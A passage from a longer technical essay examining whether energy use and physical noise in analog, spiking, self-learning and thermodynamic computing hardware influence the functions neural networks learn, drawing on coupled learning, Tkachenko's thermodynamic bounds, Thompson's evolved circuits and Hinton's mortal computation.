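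Physical noise can therefore shape the learned function, but it enters training as a number that an engineer measured and put into the software. For example, *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) measured three kinds of noise in its devices, built them into a software model, and trained a digit classifier with that model. If the real devices later became noisier, the weights would stay the same until someone repeated the measurements and the training.

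Noise can also push training towards higher energy use. In one simulation by Joksas and colleagues, devices with low conductance were much less accurate than those with high conductance. Without an energy penalty, training moved most pairs of conductances to the high end of the range, where they use the most power. The typical error was 5.4%, compared with 5.9% and 6.6% for two standard ways of choosing the pairs.

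Saving energy can also mean computing with more noise. In the same study, high-resistance devices used almost a thousand times less power than low-resistance ones, but their currents were unpredictable and not proportional to voltage. A conventionally trained network had an error of 41.6% on them. Noise-aware training cut this to 9.1%, and adding the energy penalty cut it to 7.1%, compared with 4.6% for an ordinary digital network of the same size. Choosing the low-power devices and training for them changes the function the network learns.

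Networks don't always need to be retrained to run on real analog hardware. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports on a chip with 34 large arrays of phase-change memory. The researchers retrained a small keyword-spotting network for the chip, but ran a speech-transcription network without retraining it. The transcription network's 45 million weights took up more than 140 million phase-change memory devices.

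### Chips that compute with pulses

Spiking chips borrow a different feature from nervous systems, communication by brief pulses called spikes. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, and when the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. A neuron that stays silent causes no work in the neurons it connects to. When it fires, the chip only adds a weight to each receiving neuron's total, with no multiplication, because a spike is either present or absent.

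*ShiftLIF* (2026) models the energy of a layer as

energy = T × s × (energy to add a weight + energy to move the spike + energy to read the weight)

where T is the number of time steps and s is the average number of spikes per neuron in each step. A common convention for an older generation of chips puts an addition at 0.9 picojoules and a multiply-accumulate at 4.6. With four time steps and a spike rate of 0.2, the additions for one connection take 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 picojoules, about a sixth of what the multiplication would take. With ten steps and a rate of 0.6 they take 5.4 picojoules, which is more. So spiking saves energy only if the neurons are mostly silent.

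Many published energy savings are calculated rather than measured. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports an energy saving of about 70 times for a network that reconstructs images from the activity of retinal cells. It calculates this from a count of 13.6 times fewer operations, each using about a fifth of the energy, and includes no measurements on a chip.

The formula also leaves out the energy for updating each neuron's total, which a chip may have to do whether or not a spike arrives. In *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025), these updates dominated one network's energy use, so limiting its spikes saved little energy, and it also reduced accuracy.

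### Digital chips with spikes

A spiking chip can be digital. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Intel's Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and IBM's older TrueNorth as digital. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, and IBM's HERMES combine analog and digital circuits. On the digital chips, a neuron's running total is a binary number, and the noise margins described in "How digital circuits separate logic from energy" protect it.

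SpiNNaker2 illustrates how little the energy used per switch affects what such a chip computes. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), its processing units can run at 0.5 volts and 150 megahertz or at 0.8 volts and 300 megahertz. Since the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, each switch uses about 39% as much energy in the slower mode. A program goes through the same logical states in both modes, provided it doesn't depend on real time.

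So a digital spiking chip has an energy use that depends strongly on what the network does, while premise 4 remains true of it.

### Measured energy

Katti and colleagues compare energy efficiency using the manufacturers' specifications. Loihi 2 reaches about 15 trillion operations per second per watt, and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor reaches 5.65 trillion. But an operation on one chip isn't necessarily the same as on another, and peak figures are a poor guide to efficiency on a particular task.

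Measurements on specific tasks vary widely. *All On-Board* (2026) trained a small network on Intel's Loihi 2 chip to balance a pole on a moving cart, and compared it with an ordinary central processor doing the same task. Loihi 2 drew about 600 times less power during training and made each weight update 2.8 times faster, so it was more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient for the same training success. The circuit board's label suggests that Intel makes it available to outside researchers, so the comparison is probably not Intel's own, though the Loihi 2 readings came from Intel's on-chip probes. The task is tiny, and a central processor is a weak baseline for neural networks.

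*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares simulations of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* on Loihi 2 and on a small Nvidia Jetson computer running NEURON, a standard simulation program. Loihi 2 used between 0.046% and 0.105% of the Jetson's energy. The saving was greater for the larger network because the run time on Loihi 2 barely grew with size. Part of the saving may come from the software, since NEURON is a general-purpose program. The worm's network had not been trained for any task.

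*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared Loihi 2, a spiking chip, with a graphics processor at describing images as combinations of a few basic patterns. Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy, which excludes what a chip draws when idle, but the graphics processor was many times faster in some settings.

The energy used to move data on and off a neuromorphic chip can also cancel the saving. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 ran each step of a small simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor, but loading the network and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times more energy than on ordinary machines.

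### What a price on spikes does

Because spikes use energy, researchers often add a penalty for them to the training loss. A spike that doesn't improve the network's answers then raises the total loss, so training tends to remove it. This is the closest equivalent in ordinary training to the pressure against useless memory that the theorem suggests for organisms.

*The Sparsity Ceiling* (2026) tested such a penalty on two tasks. The first was to sort pictures of clothing into ten categories. Without a penalty, the neurons in the network's two layers fired in 16% and 27% of time steps, and accuracy was 74.7%. With a penalty that pulled the rate towards 5%, the neurons fired at almost exactly that rate and accuracy was 76.6%, so the extra spikes had not improved accuracy. A matching network without spikes scored 88.1%.

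A simpler penalty that penalized every spike, with no target, silenced the network completely, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

On the second task, predicting the next character of a text, a strong penalty with a target of 10% only reduced firing from 63% to 50% of time steps. The prediction loss hardly changed, from 3.45 to 3.48 bits per character, but a similar network without spikes did much better, at 2.62. A third experiment, in which networks had to copy a sequence from memory, suggests why firing is harder to reduce on text. The more items the network had to remember, the more its neurons had to fire to reach a given accuracy, so the penalty can remove only the activity that the task's memory doesn't require.

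Results elsewhere are mixed. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on several tasks in succession and adjusted their spike budgets along the way. On handwritten digits, the spike rate fell from 15.31% to 8.07% and accuracy improved. On recordings from event cameras, which report only changes in brightness, the method raised accuracy by letting the networks fire more. Accuracy on hand gestures rose 17.45 percentage points with a 0.24-point increase in spike rate, but accuracy on moving pictures of objects rose only 4.16 points with a 6.07-point increase.

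*Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) found that a mild penalty reduced activity in networks that control movement, but a strong one could destabilise training. The researchers left the penalty out of their final model.

The clothing and gesture results suggest that a spike penalty changes the learned function. But the program computes the penalty from a count of spikes, so it would work just as well in a simulation on a graphics processor, where most spiking networks are trained.

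### How far each kind of hardware goes

| Hardware | Does energy depend on the weights? | Does physical noise change the output? | Does energy influence training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | Somewhat, through bit flips | No, apart from faults and changes in the order of additions | Only if people or programs respond to it |
| Digital spiking chip | Strongly, through the spikes they cause | No, apart from faults | Only if people or programs respond to it |
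| Analog crossbar running a network trained elsewhere | Strongly, through conductance | Yes | Only if people or programs respond to it |
| Analog crossbar that also trains | Strongly, through conductance | Yes, and the errors enter the weights | Not through an ordinary gradient |

Most systems in use or nearly in use belong in the second and third rows. Katti and colleagues note that Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip, but that most neuromorphic processors run networks trained elsewhere. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds analog crossbars well suited to running networks with fixed weights, but describes training on them as an open problem for most kinds of model.

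Training a network on the chip isn't enough to let energy influence what it learns. The pole-balancing network trained entirely on Loihi 2, but it used integer arithmetic with 8-bit weights, and its updates depended on how well the pole stayed up. The energy probes took measurements that played no part in training.

Training on an analog crossbar exposes the weights to physics more directly than training on digital hardware. Each update has to change a physical conductance, and the change is rarely exactly the right size. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) explains that errors from repeated updates affect later calculations, including the gradients used for the next updates. The chip's noise therefore helps determine the final weights without an engineer having to simulate it.

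Changing the conductances also takes energy. *Modeling Memristor-Based Neural Networks with Manhattan Update* (2025) estimates that writing accounts for 90 to 95% of the energy its networks use in training. In simulations, holding one device of each pair fixed and updating only the other saved more than 45% of the training energy when the range of conductances was narrowest. The researchers imposed that rule. An ordinary update would not have produced it, because the gradient of the loss does not depend on how much energy a write takes.

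In phase-change memory, drift lowers conductance over time, which moves every weight to a setting that uses less power without an engineer's involvement. But this isn't a case of power use guiding learning, because drift affects useful and useless weights alike. Karfakis and Gupta correct for the average drop in conductance by scaling the outputs back up, and a chip that kept training would raise the conductances again wherever their decline increased the training loss. For a device's power use to guide its learning, it would have to enter the rule that changes the weights, as it does in some of the machines in "Machines that learn by physical relaxation".

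## Machines that learn by physical relaxation

On most chips, a program computes each change to the weights. In physical learning, the device's own relaxation adjusts its parameters instead. The device moves towards lower values of some physical quantity, usually its energy or the power it dissipates, so premise 5, that the training loss contains no term for heat, may not hold for it.

### Computing by settling

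A few resistors can compute without instructions. Suppose two resistors with equal conductance are connected in series between an input at 0.4 volts and ground, and the output is the voltage at the point where they meet. The output settles at 0.2 volts, the value at which the resistors dissipate the least power as heat. If each has a conductance of 1 in arbitrary units, they dissipate 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 units of power. Holding the output at 0.3 volts would raise that to 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10.

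Larger networks settle in the same way. An outside source fixes the voltages at the inputs, and the other nodes reach the voltages that minimise the dissipated power. The conductances act as the weights, because changing them changes the output for a given input.

The network minimises power only by adjusting its voltages, while the conductances stay fixed. Ordinary resistors don't become more efficient with use, so learning requires another mechanism.

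### One learning step

A method called coupled learning compares two states of the circuit. In the free state, the outside source fixes only the input. In the clamped state, it also holds the output at the correct value, say 0.3 volts, or nudges it part of the way there.

| Resistor | Voltage drop, free | Voltage drop, clamped | Free² − clamped² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
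| Output to ground | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Each resistor then changes its conductance in proportion to its value in the last column. If the change is ten times that value, the conductances become 1.3 and 0.5, and the free output rises from 0.2 to 0.289 volts. Each resistor uses only the voltages at its own ends, so nothing in the circuit has to calculate a gradient for the whole network.

The rule comes from the difference between the clamped and free power, which is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 here. This difference can't be negative, because the free state has the lowest power, and it is zero only when the free output is correct. In the two-resistor circuit, the difference equals the total conductance times the squared error, or 2 × 0.1². In larger networks with small nudges, the rule closely follows gradient descent on the error. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio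 introduced in 2017, works on a similar principle.

The output is correct whenever the first resistor has three times the conductance of the second. Conductances of 1.5 and 0.5 dissipate 0.06 units of power, while conductances of 0.3 and 0.1 dissipate 0.012. Both circuits compute the same function, and in each the clamped and free states are identical, so the learning rule changes neither circuit. Although the rule is derived from dissipated power, it doesn't favour the circuit that dissipates less.

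There is a small exception during training. The total conductance multiplies the squared error, so lowering the total conductance also reduces the difference in power. The changes in the table, for example, add up to −0.02. This effect disappears as the output becomes correct.

### A circuit that trains itself

Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues built a self-learning circuit with 32 adjustable connections (*Machine Learning Without a Processor*, 2023). It contains two copies of the same transistor network, one for the free state and one for the clamped state. Each pair of matching transistors shares a capacitor, whose voltage sets how well both conduct. A small circuit beside each pair charges or discharges this capacitor at a rate proportional to free² − clamped². With their component values and a learning step of 100 microseconds, the changes in the table would be about +4 and −7 millivolts.

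The transistors' conductance also depends on the voltages at their ends, so the network can learn functions that a network of ordinary resistors can't. One is XOR, in which the output should switch only when exactly one of two inputs is high. The circuit learned it from four examples in about five seconds, and the error fell nearly to zero. It also learned to fit a curve through eight points in about four seconds, correcting the average first, then the slope and finally the curvature. It followed the same order on 29 curve-fitting tasks.

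The error never reached exactly zero, because small flaws in the update circuits kept shifting the capacitor voltages even after the network had found a solution. Dillavou and colleagues point out that these errors needn't build up as the network grows, since each transistor corrects itself using its own voltages and no computer has to model the whole circuit accurately.

Once trained, the network settles on an answer in about a microsecond and dissipates 10 to 20 picojoules per transistor, several billion times the Landauer limit. During training, the update circuits draw about 100 milliwatts per pair, thousands of times more than the 10 to 20 microwatts each transistor dissipates as the network settles. The learning rule compares the network's own power but doesn't include the power drawn by the update circuits, so it leaves out nearly all the energy used in training.

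### Larger circuits in simulation

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* that nobody had demonstrated a nonlinear circuit of this kind with more than 32 transistor connections. They simulated larger circuits using the manufacturer's model of a commercial transistor.

| Task | Transistors | Test accuracy | With noise and mismatched transistors | Simple digital comparison |
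|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals, two classes | 147 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 87.5% (logistic regression) |
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 1,247 | 98.1% | 96.9% | About 96% (linear classifier) |

The radar test set has only 71 examples, so one more mistake would lower the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The digit images are 8 × 8 pixels, much smaller than the images modern networks classify.

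Their largest circuit, with 13,664 transistors, predicted the next token in sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. With a cautious setting for choosing tokens, every sentence it generated followed the grammar, and 57% of them had not appeared in the training text. The circuit's inputs came from a language model that others had trained on scientific papers, so it did not learn the meanings of the tokens from scratch.

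Neither the digit circuit nor the language circuit has nodes between the inputs and outputs. In the language circuit, the clamped state fixes the voltage at both ends of every transistor. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether the learning signal would reach transistors deep inside a layered network.

In the digit circuit, 18% of the transistors ended up with gate voltages too low to conduct. Pandey and colleagues compare this to pruning, in which engineers remove a network's least important connections. Turning these transistors off probably also saved power, but the learning rule did it because it reduced the error.

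### Why the free state matters

It might seem simpler to let the weights relax along with everything else. Suppose a neuron has value x, input u and weight w, and its energy is

½x² − wux

Early physical models of neural networks used similar energies. The neuron settles at x = wu, where its energy is −½w²u². If the input u is 1 and the correct output x is 2, the correct weight w is 2.

| Weight | Energy with output clamped at 2 | Energy with output free | Difference |
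|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | −8 | 2 |

If the weight relaxed with the output either clamped or free, it would pass the correct value of 2 and grow without limit, because the energy would keep falling. The error would then keep growing too. Subtracting the free-output energy from the clamped-output energy cancels this drift and leaves ½(2 − w)², which is lowest at the correct weight.

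In the 2025 version of his paper, Tkachenko states the general condition for simple relaxation to work. The lowest free energy the network can reach when only its inputs are fixed must not depend on its weights or biases. The weights must also relax much more slowly than the neurons. Otherwise, physical relaxation drives the parameters towards low free energy, which need not mean low error.

Both kinds of machine must remove thermodynamic bias to learn the intended function. A digital chip does this by restoring its signals at every gate, which prevents heat from favouring some weights over others. A machine that learns by relaxing has no such protection, so its designer has to choose either an energy function that favours no weights when the output is free or a learning rule that cancels the bias.

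### A network with constant free energy

Tkachenko's own network satisfies the condition by design. He gives each neuron an energy of

(κ/2) × (x − the value that the network's formula prescribes)²

where κ sets how strongly the neuron resists departing from that value. The energy is a bowl with its lowest point at the correct output. Changing the input, the weights or the bias moves the bowl sideways but doesn't change its shape or depth. Heat makes the neuron fluctuate by the same amount wherever the bowl is, so the average energy and the uncertainty, and therefore the free energy, stay the same.

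In a deep network, the centre of each bowl depends on the fluctuating values in the previous layer. But the last layer contributes the same free energy whatever those values are, so the calculation can remove that layer first, then the one before it, and so on. The result is exact at any temperature.

Training this network requires only clamping the output at the correct value. With an input of 1, a weight of 1, a target of 2 and κ = 1, the energy is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5, which is also the loss. A force pulls the weight towards 2 and vanishes when the weight reaches it. In deeper networks, the forces between neighbouring layers balance in exactly the pattern that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, would calculate.

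So premise 5 is false for this machine, since its loss is an energy. But Tkachenko chose the energy function so that this energy equals the error. The energy is lowest for the function that best fits the training data, with no separate reward for using less energy.

### Why a single dip avoids Landauer's cost

The August 2026 version of Tkachenko's paper finds no minimum energy for running this network infinitely slowly, because each input gives the network's energy landscape only one dip.

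Suppose the input moves a neuron's bowl far enough that a single jump would waste 50 kT. Moving it in 100 equal steps, letting the neuron settle after each, would waste 0.5 kT in total, and more steps would waste even less. The neuron's position depends only on the current input and thermal noise, so no step has to erase a record of which of two dips it was in.

Landauer's particle sits in an energy landscape with two dips, and the barrier between them preserves a record of the past after the signal has gone. Erasing that record releases at least the heat set by Landauer's limit, however slowly it happens. Tkachenko concludes that the limit applies to memory made of long-lived alternative states, not to computation as such.

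This agrees with the theorem about prediction. When a signal changes in tiny steps, its next value is almost the same as its present one, so nearly everything the neuron records about the present value also predicts the next one.

Some analog machines still have to release a minimum amount of heat. The 2025 version also analyses machines in which each neuron switches on or off and must return to off before the next input. If 10% of the neurons switch on each time, resetting them releases at least 0.33 kT per neuron, because each neuron's two states act as a bit.

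### The cost of speed and of learning

No useful machine can run infinitely slowly. Moving a neuron's value through a distance Δ in time τ takes Δ²/(μτ) of work against friction, where μ is its mobility, the speed it reaches per unit of force. Heat makes the value fluctuate by about √(kT/κ), so Δ must be at least that large for the answer to be distinguishable from noise. Since the neuron takes about 1/(μκ) to settle, the smallest cost is roughly

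kT × (settling time / τ)

At the fastest usable speed, τ is about equal to the settling time, and the energy used is about kT. Tkachenko finds that a whole network needs about kT per dimension of its widest layer. This energy doesn't depend on the number of weights, because the machine uses energy only to move the neurons' values, and the shape of the energy landscape does the multiplications. For a model with 65 billion weights, he estimates about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, about five orders of magnitude below his Landauer figure for digital hardware and thirteen below what that hardware actually uses.

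He tested this in a simulation of a small digit classifier with 1,510 parameters. The work fell in proportion to the time allowed, as predicted. The work also fell at very high speeds, but only because the network had no time to respond to the input, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

Training needs a minimum amount of energy, however slowly it runs. Heat makes the weights fluctuate, and the learned weights stand out from these fluctuations only if training lowers the average energy by more than about kT per weight. Tkachenko therefore estimates a minimum of a few kT per weight for all of training. At one kT each, 671 billion weights would need less than three billionths of a joule. At his estimate of 0.2 joules per token, real training over 15 trillion tokens uses about three trillion joules.

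A few kT per weight is only the threshold at which learning becomes possible. In his simulation, the shortfall from the best accuracy, as a fraction, was about 560 divided by the energy dissipated per weight, in units of kT and with a correction for disagreement between training examples. By that formula, getting within one percentage point of the best accuracy takes at least 56,000 kT per weight. That is still tiny compared with what current hardware uses, but the formula comes from one small network and may not hold for larger ones.

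The 2025 version of the theory put the minimum energy at about 2 kT per weight for every training example. In the 2026 version, the main energy term is no longer multiplied by the size of the dataset. For a large language model, the 2025 estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token, while the 2026 estimate is 10⁻¹⁴ joules at full speed and 10⁻²² in the slow limit.

Neither figure includes the energy needed to store the result. Because the free energy is the same for all weights, nothing holds them in place after training. Keeping them requires some form of latch, and Tkachenko does not count the energy for writing, holding and resetting it. If the latch has several stable positions, Landauer's limit could still apply there. The earlier version suggests training the network at a higher temperature than it runs at, so that the weights can move during training and stay fixed afterwards.

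His analysis covers ordinary layers of neurons but not attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different tokens. It also leaves out the energy needed to control the device and convert signals, which dominates in real machines.

Premise 4 fails for this machine as well, because temperature affects the final weights. In the simulations, networks at higher temperatures learned less accurately, and some got worse after initially learning. But thermal noise gives no advantage to weights that discard useless memory.

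### Circuits trained to use less power

Engineers can also put the thermodynamic preference back deliberately. Stern, Dillavou and colleagues (2023), in *Physical learning of power-efficient solutions*, did this with coupled learning. A journal published the work the following year as *Training self-learning circuits for power-efficient solutions* (2024). Their rule changes each conductance in proportion to

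(1 − λ) × free² − clamped²

where λ sets the importance of saving power. With λ at zero, this is the original rule. With λ at 1, the free state drops out and the rule only lowers the power of the clamped state, which is the kind of drift that the free state normally cancels.

For values in between, every conductance falls slightly even when the output is correct. In the two-resistor circuit, for example, if no conductance can go below 0.1, the lowest-power version with the correct output has conductances of 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the first conductance saves power but moves the output away from 0.3 volts.

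| First conductance | Power saved | Output error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.9% | 2.6 millivolts | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.27 | 2.7% | 8.1 millivolts | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Tripling the change roughly triples the saving but makes the squared error ten times larger. Stern and colleagues derived the same pattern for networks in general. For small λ, the power saved is proportional to λ and the squared error to λ². A small power saving therefore causes almost no loss of accuracy, and the first savings come from choosing among circuits that compute the same function.

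They tested the rule on a self-learning transistor network like the one Dillavou and colleagues built. In each of 150 tasks, the network had to bring two output nodes to specified voltages while two other nodes stayed at the top and bottom of the range. As they raised λ, average power fell and average error rose. Noise already limited the circuit's accuracy, so a small λ added little error.

In a simulation with 64 nodes, the network learned to identify iris species from flower measurements. The rule cut the power by about half with little loss of accuracy. Classification makes this easier because the output voltages can shift considerably without changing the predicted species.

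In simulations, Stern and colleagues also found that networks that started with low conductances learned equally accurate solutions that used much less power, without any change to the learning rule. This is possible because scaling all the conductances down by the same factor leaves the outputs unchanged. However, very low conductances slowed training and would require more precise hardware.

Of these devices, this circuit comes closest to a thermodynamic selection pressure on a learned function. Its learning rule responds to its actual voltages, and a change in its power changes how it learns without a program calculating anything. Pressure to save power also made the circuit less accurate. The theorem links efficiency to prediction, but here the savings came from lower currents, as they did in the underfed mice.

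Dillavou and colleagues themselves compare the circuit to the mice. In the circuit, λ has an effect like leptin's, but an experimenter chose its value. Stern and colleagues also simulated a version in which λ rose when the error was below a chosen tolerance and fell when it was above. This reduces the circuit's energy use as far as the error tolerance allows, but doesn't reduce it further when energy is scarce. Getting most of the benefit also took 5 to 10 times as much training energy as stopping once the error was acceptable.

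### A computer driven by thermal noise

A thermodynamic computer uses thermal noise to help carry out its calculation, whereas most computers use energy to suppress it. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) simulated one with 74 fluctuating units, which could be voltages in a circuit or the positions of small mechanical oscillators. Their energy depends on the input and on adjustable couplings between the units. After receiving an image, the units drift and jiggle for a fixed time, and the most positive of ten output units gives the answer.

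Whitelam used an ordinary program to train the simulated computer. The first step was to train a conventional network to recognise handwritten digits. Whitelam then constructed paths along which the computer's units would move towards the values of that network's neurons, and used gradient descent to adjust the couplings to make those paths as probable as possible. The simulated computer identified 92.0% of new digits correctly when its output was averaged over ten runs per image, compared with 97.3% for the conventional network.

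| Energy to classify one digit | Amount | How Whitelam obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the thermodynamic computer's units | About 10⁴ kT | Simulation |
| Whole thermodynamic computer | About 10⁵ kT | Projection for future hardware |
| Conventional network on digital hardware | About 5 × 10¹² kT | Estimate of 1 picojoule per multiply-accumulate |

Whitelam concludes that the thermodynamic computer would use less than a ten-millionth as much energy. The comparison favors the thermodynamic computer because the projection covers the inputs, the couplings and the heat from the units, but not the electronics that read the answer or control the timing. Tkachenko cites a real device, a probabilistic circuit made of transistors, that uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 500,000 kT, to update one cell.

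Thermal noise is part of the computation in this machine, so the output depends on the temperature. But the energy used did not affect the training. Whitelam trained the couplings with a loss that measured how well the machine imitated the conventional network, and calculated the heat afterwards.

He notes that a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidates, could train such a device directly in hardware. In simulation this took about 10¹³ runs, while gradient descent took fewer than a million. But the genetic algorithm needs no accurate model of the device, so it could also correct for manufacturing flaws.

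### Circuits tied to one piece of hardware

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had already evolved circuits on real hardware in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic gates engineers can rewire by loading a string of bits. He ran the chip without its clock and let a genetic algorithm configure a patch of 100 cells. He scored each configuration by how well its output distinguished a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone.

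After several thousand generations, the algorithm found a circuit that did this almost perfectly. The circuit relied on physical effects that a digital designer would have excluded. Some cells had no wired path to the output, but fixing their values still made the circuit perform worse, possibly because they affected other cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked well only within a range of about 10 degrees Celsius and performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

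The chip had the same transistors with or without the clock. Without the clock, however, the computation depended on the exact voltages and delays, and knowing the configuration bits was no longer enough to predict the output. Whether Premise 4 holds therefore depends as much on how people use a chip as on what it is made of.

But the algorithm scored Thompson's circuit only on how well it told the tones apart, so the circuit was not under thermodynamic selection. Two configurations that did this equally well would have scored the same even if one used twice the power.

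Hinton generalised the idea in 2022 with what he called mortal computation. He proposed giving up the ability to move weights between machines and letting each device learn to use its own analog quirks, which could make it far cheaper to build and run. The learned weights would be useful only on that device and lost when it failed. An old device could pass on its knowledge by showing a new one the right responses to many inputs.

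A device is more mortal the more closely its weights fit its hardware. Pandey and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding random flaws to the transistors of their trained digit circuit. Accuracy barely changed until the flaws were more than ten times as large as those expected in the commercial transistors. This suggests the weights could be copied to another circuit of the same design, although someone would first have to read them out. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, lost accuracy even when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

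A mortal device would break premise 4, because its physical details would help determine what it computes and learns, though it could still learn entirely from its errors. In Hinton's proposal, low energy use is a reason to build the hardware, but each device need not prefer weights that save energy.

### Energy that runs a function and energy that selects it

All of these machines use energy to carry out their functions, but energy use affects which function is selected only if weights that use less energy are more likely to be kept. In Thompson's experiment, Whitelam's simulation and ordinary coupled learning, selection depends on whether the output is right. The modified rule of Stern and colleagues does select for low power, but people set how heavily it penalizes power use.

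An organism's environment determines how much energy it gains by being accurate. A device would face something similar if it had to run on a limited store of energy and refill it by doing its task well. Suppose each correct answer earned 10 units of energy. A circuit that is right 95% of the time and uses 6 units per answer would gain 3.5 units per answer on average, while one that is right 90% of the time and uses 5 units would gain 4, so the less accurate circuit would do better. If each correct answer earned 100 units, the gains would be 89 and 85, and the more accurate circuit would do better. The function that lasted would therefore depend on how plentiful energy was.

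Selection would also require many such devices that differ in how they are built or how they learn, and a way for the successful ones to leave more copies. The copies could inherit the circuit layout, the starting conductances or a rule that raises λ when the energy store runs low, without inheriting the weights. Animals similarly inherit genes and a capacity to learn, but not their parents' memories. The energy total would also have to include the update circuits, because a device that saves microwatts in its network but uses 100 milliwatts per connection to learn would soon run out of energy.

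Even then, the theorem about useless memory might have little influence. At 10 to 20 picojoules per transistor, discarding one useless bit would save less than one part in three billion of the energy, and selection would favour lower currents and more efficient update circuits long before so small a saving had any effect. The theorem could shape what the devices learned only if they also ran close to the thermodynamic limit, where Tkachenko's network operates only in theory and simulation.
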